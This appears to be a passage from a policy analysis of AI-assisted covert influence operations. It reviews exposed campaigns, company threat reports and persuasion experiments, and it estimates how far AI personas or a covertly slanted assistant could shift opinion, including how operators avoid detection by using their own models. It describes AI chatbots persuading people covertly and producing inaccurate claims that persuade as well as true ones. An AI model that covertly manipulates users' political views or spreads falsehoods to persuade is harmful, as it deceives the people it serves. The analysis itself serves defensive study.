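| CopyCop | No total; some stories spread widely | Clemson University | US Treasury, through sanctions on the Moscow institute |
| Burke Institute | About 400 followers on Meta's platforms; more on Telegram | OpenAI | OpenAI and Meta |
| Spamouflage | About 560,000 Page followers, many of them not real supporters | Platforms and Graphika | Platforms; US prosecutors |
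| GoLaxy's system | None measured | Vanderbilt University | No takedown reported |
| American accounts removed in 2022 | 0.49 likes per tweet | Twitter and Meta | Twitter and Meta; the Pentagon reviewed its own work |
| Philippine vaccine campaign | At least 300 accounts; effect unknown | Reuters, after a private warning from Facebook | X |
| LKM's news sites | 8,913 articles, little engagement | Anthropic | Anthropic |
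| Imitation of an Iranian activist | Mainly the group's own channels | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Companies or journalists first exposed eight of the ten campaigns, and university researchers exposed the other two, CopyCop and GoLaxy. No military command made any of the ten public, although intelligence agencies may have known about some of them first. Cyber Command must have studied the Internet Research Agency closely to cut off its internet connection, but the agency had been publicly known for years by then.

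Companies increasingly find campaigns through information from each other. OpenAI's information led Meta to the Burke Institute accounts and Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya. Google's analysts led Meta to a network described in Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), and Meta then found links between that network and an operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had already reported. Investigators outside the industry also help. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on Russian mercenaries, started Anthropic's investigation in Bangui. Anthropic's staff started the other seven of its nine cases themselves.

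These tips replace some of the work that an American government office would once have coordinated. The companies can close accounts and publish findings, but unlike a government, they cannot compel a suspect to talk, search a contractor's office or impose sanctions. No law requires OpenAI to tell Meta what it has found.

Governments took part in the response to four of the ten campaigns: the Internet Research Agency, Doppelganger, CopyCop and Spamouflage. Justice and finance ministries and the EU responded mainly with charges, sanctions and seizures. Cyber Command's two-day block is the only military action on the list. When operators work from a known building, a command can reach them where police cannot.

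Removal rarely ends a campaign. Doppelganger returned within weeks of its 2026 pause, and OpenAI had to ban the Stop News operators again a year after exposing them. But the operators lose their audience with each ban. Meta argues that this pressure has lowered the quality of Doppelganger's output. The agency's network of 1,300 followers is consistent with that, but also with a contractor that cared more about how much it produced than about the result.

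Leaked papers from the Social Design Agency support the second explanation. The historian Thomas Rid, who studied them in 2024, found that the agency told its funders that Western exposure of its work was evidence of success. If so, publicity harms a contractor less than losing accounts or money, and a public warning works best when it helps voters recognise a false site without making the campaign sound powerful.

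### What the caught cases leave out

All ten counts come from campaigns that somebody caught, so six out of ten is not an estimate of the share of the world's covert persuasion that contractors handle. A contractor is probably easier to find than a small team inside an intelligence service, because it serves several clients, keeps billing records and employs people who may leak them. Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable ones and "aren't typical misuse", so its nine cases can't be used to estimate a rate either.

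Which campaigns are exposed also depends on where investigators look. Meta has removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began to publish its results. Meta counts a network of 7,700 accounts as one, so the low Chinese figure does not mean that China does little. Taiwan's intelligence bureau counted several times that many false accounts in 2025 alone, though on a wider range of platforms. American commands may be underrepresented because American companies have stronger reasons to be discreet about their own government, although Twitter and Meta did expose the 2022 accounts.

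An AI company can see only the people who use its own models. CopyCop runs its own software, and the Chinese operator behind the Cyber Special Operations spread the work over several models. The cases published by AI companies therefore overrepresent people who were careless or had no alternative. Better-funded services are less likely to have their work appear in these companies' reports.

Conversations are also harder for outsiders to find than posts. Graphika could study the 2022 tweets because they were public, but only the two parties and the platform can see a persona's private messages to a voter. Anthropic could detect the conversations in the Iranian case because its model was writing them. If the operators of the 200 personas ran their own model, the AI companies would see nothing and independent researchers would see only the accounts' public activity. Discovery would then depend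 on the platform or on a voter who became suspicious.

The exposed campaigns may have reached few people because they were ineffective or because companies stopped them early, and it is hard to tell which. Evidence on accounts that stayed online favours the first explanation, at least for ordinary posts. Researchers at Two Six Technologies, an American defence contractor, found that a typical false account in Russian and Chinese networks received one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts, according to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year did far better, with tens of thousands of followers each. According to DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, AI can raise the quantity and quality of campaigns, but whether they change public opinion remains in question.

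### What the companies gain from publishing

Every company that publishes these findings has an interest in how they look. Meta emphasises that its defences still work against campaigns that use AI, and outsiders cannot check its claim that it blocks most Doppelganger advertisements before anyone sees them. Anthropic reports the requests that Claude refused and notes that no influence campaign used its most capable models, which is useful to know but also good advertising. Recorded Future and Google both sell threat intelligence to governments and companies, so they benefit when customers take the threat seriously.

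OpenAI had its most direct interest in a report it published in June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The report described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to produce material about American AI policy. One group posted criticism of data centres under invented American identities. OpenAI needs many new data centres, and many Americans oppose them for their own reasons, such as electricity prices. The finding may be accurate, but it could also help the company by associating its critics with a foreign state.

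OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) makes the case more convincing with evidence that a platform would not normally have. According to the report, the same accounts asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which discussed how to keep the operation secret. Ordinary critics of data centres do not write such reports. This shows that the posters answered to superiors, although it does not identify those superiors.

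The companies also have something to lose by publishing, which is a reason to believe them. In each report, a company admits that its own product helped a propagandist, and Meta's exposure of American military accounts is unlikely to have pleased its home government. Findings are most trustworthy when a second body with different interests has confirmed them. Meta and OpenAI each had their own data on the Burke Institute, while the Treasury, Clemson University and Recorded Future reached similar conclusions about CopyCop. The findings on LKM, the Malaysian platform and the imitation activist rest mainly on Anthropic's account.

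Selective publication could mislead governments about where to put their effort. If ministers plan from these reports, they will prepare for marketing companies that use well-known chatbots and do not write their own material. A command or intelligence service that has seen a more sophisticated campaign has no duty to tell the public, and may prefer to keep watching it.

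## What persuasion experiments imply for the division of work

Records of exposed influence campaigns cover accounts and followers, but rarely show whether anyone's opinion changed. Experiments measure this directly by randomly assigning people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation and then comparing their opinions. The participants have already agreed to talk, so predicting the effect of a real campaign also requires evidence on how many people would answer a stranger's chatbot.

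### Software against champions

The hardest test of AI against skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with software about a non-political topic.

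The AI models moved opinion about 13 points more than the control chat. Ordinary participants paid to argue the same case moved it 4.7 points, and professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved it 6.9. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, researched them on paid time and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and tried again, but they did not clearly improve.

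The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers slowed it to a human pace of about 50 words every minute and a half. At full speed it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best, so the AI's advantage probably came from how much information it supplied.

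In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 percent.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested that providing information was the main way to make AI more persuasive. The study tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 issues. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Giving them personal details about the participant added less than half a percentage point on average. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

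The same team also trained software to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most. With this software, the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. Accuracy fell as persuasion improved. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

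### Eight weeks of hints

A state could also try to influence people through an assistant they already use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built their own assistant and let participants get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening, but only briefly and at most once per conversation. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

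The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The eight weeks of hints moved it by 1 point, which was within the margin of error. On a broader index of three questions, the hints had an effect that was only just statistically significant, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The assistant had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The hints were also weak. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many openings did not change their views any more than the others.

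### How far a population would move

The average shift in a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on those reached. Experiments with paid participants reach close to 100 percent of them, a far larger share than real campaigns reach in a population.

For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73, or 0.9 percent, wrote at least two messages. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate in the April 2026 election sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters. Just over 10,000 replied, which is also 0.9 percent. The candidate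 won easily, but nobody measured whether the assistant changed any votes.

A partner in another texting firm gave a higher reply rate, 5 to 10 percent, in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts, so 0.5 to 2 percent of all recipients did so.

The table applies the effects that Velez and colleagues measured to different levels of reach. For the hints, a person counts as "reached" if the assistant argued its assigned side at least once, which it did with about half of the group. The effect on each person reached was therefore about 2 points.

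| Design | Share reached | Effect on each person reached | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation, everyone paid to take part | 100% | 21 points | 21 points |
| Open conversation, offered by advertisement | 0.9% | 21 points | 0.19 points |
| Hints, everyone uses the assistant | 51% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Hints, a fifth of the population uses it | 10% | 2 points | 0.2 points |

Outside the laboratory, the open conversation loses nearly all of its advantage, and better writing would restore little of it. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was about 69 percent more effective than the average one. An improvement of that size would raise the effect from 0.19 points to 0.31, whereas persuading 5 percent of people to talk would raise it to about 1 point. Tappin (2025) argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure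 Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones.

The 200 personas would run into the same limit. If each wrote to 50 strangers a day for 100 days, they would contact a million people. If about 0.9 percent of those contacts led to real conversations, the personas would have about 8,800 conversations and change about 1,900 minds, or 0.02 percent of an electorate of ten million. They could easily handle that many conversations, but they would not have enough accounts for approaching strangers or enough strangers willing to answer.

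Cost estimates depend heavily on assumptions about attention. Chen and colleagues calculated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their survey, while advertisements would keep only 1 percent of their survey effect, the lowest estimate from their 12 experts. The median estimate was 14 percent, which would cut the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter. Newer models may compare better with advertisements, since Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements among 19,145 people. However, their survey did not show how to get voters to start talking to a chatbot.

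### Skills and traces

Herbert Lin argued that PSYOP specialists should handle persuasion because they know what to say. The experiments weaken that reasoning as it applies to writing and argument, because a small model with the right training can supply both. In the 2025 study, models told to use personal stories, shared values or patient listening did no better than models told to supply facts, and some did worse than models given no strategy.

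The scarce skills are now choosing whom to approach, getting a first reply and giving people a reason to come back. PSYOP units study audiences, which helps with all three. Advertising agencies also do this work every day, which may be one reason contractors appear so often in exposed campaigns. A cyber command lacks both kinds of experience, although its staff could help obtain accounts.

An organisation that already has transcripts of many conversations has a further advantage, because it can use them as training data. The researchers trained the software that picks replies on 56,283 earlier conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, does not share most of the transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

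Accuracy would also be hard to supervise. At 37 claims per conversation, the personas' 8,800 conversations would contain more than 300,000 checkable claims. A government that wanted to be truthful would need software to check them. The researchers used software that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence.

Each way of reaching people leaves a different trace:

| Method | Trace | Who could see it |
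|---|---|---|
| Advertisements that invite a chat | Payments, an advertiser's account, the advertisement itself | The platform and anyone who sees the advertisement |
| Personas that write to strangers | Large numbers of unanswered first messages | The platform or phone company; recipients who report them |
| A popular assistant with altered instructions | Slanted answers to ordinary questions | The company; outside auditors who keep asking the same questions |

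A low reply rate helps defenders. If one person in 113 replies, as in the Meta test, then for each conversation 112 other people saw the approach and might report it. Personas that first build a public following would leave fewer witnesses but take more time.

The altered assistant is the only method in the table that might involve a break-in. Network defenders would have an intrusion to find if an outsider changed a company's instructions to its model, but not if the company's owner or government ordered the change. Auditors could still catch an ordered change by comparing the model's answers over time, and users might notice too. Participants in the hints group rated their assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it.

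AI labels may do little to reduce persuasion once a conversation has begun. NPR reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients when they are talking to a virtual assistant. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. A label might still reduce the number of people who reply, which that experiment did not measure.

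### Where the inference could fail

Nearly all the participants were paid, which probably inflates the effect of a conversation because paid people read carefully and stay to the end. This strengthens the conclusion that attention is the limit. Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million voters and enrolled 4,423 of them. But people who willingly talk to a persona for weeks may be lonelier or more trusting than the average volunteer, and so easier to persuade. None of these experiments followed such a relationship.

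The largest studies took place in Britain and the United States. Hause Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also ran experiments in Canada and Poland and found meaningful shifts in candidate preference in both. In their American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). This effect was well below those on policy questions, as one would expect when most voters had already made up their minds. All four countries are prosperous democracies with many sources of news, unlike some of the places where Russian and Chinese campaigns are most active.

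Earlier experiments usually followed participants for about a month, when between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. At that rate, fewer than 300 of the personas' 1,900 converts would still hold their new view. A persona could return to the same people to renew the effect, but researchers have not yet tested whether repeated open conversations have a cumulative effect. Velez and colleagues found no growth over eight weeks, though with hints too slight to settle the question.

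Changes in opinion may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. A campaign might also aim only to make people doubt what they believe. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days but never more confident. That effect fits the Russian and Chinese interest in eroding trust better than it fits an attempt to win votes.

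The experiments include no wartime audience, which is their most serious limit for a military reader. Civilians under bombardment look urgently for news, so far more than 1 percent might answer a stranger who offers a safe route out. An occupying army may also control the phone network, which would make civilians much easier to reach. Soldiers at the front can be harder to reach because their commanders can take away their phones. PSYOP units have long experience with both audiences, while an advertising agency has almost none. The agency's skills may matter more in a foreign election in peacetime.
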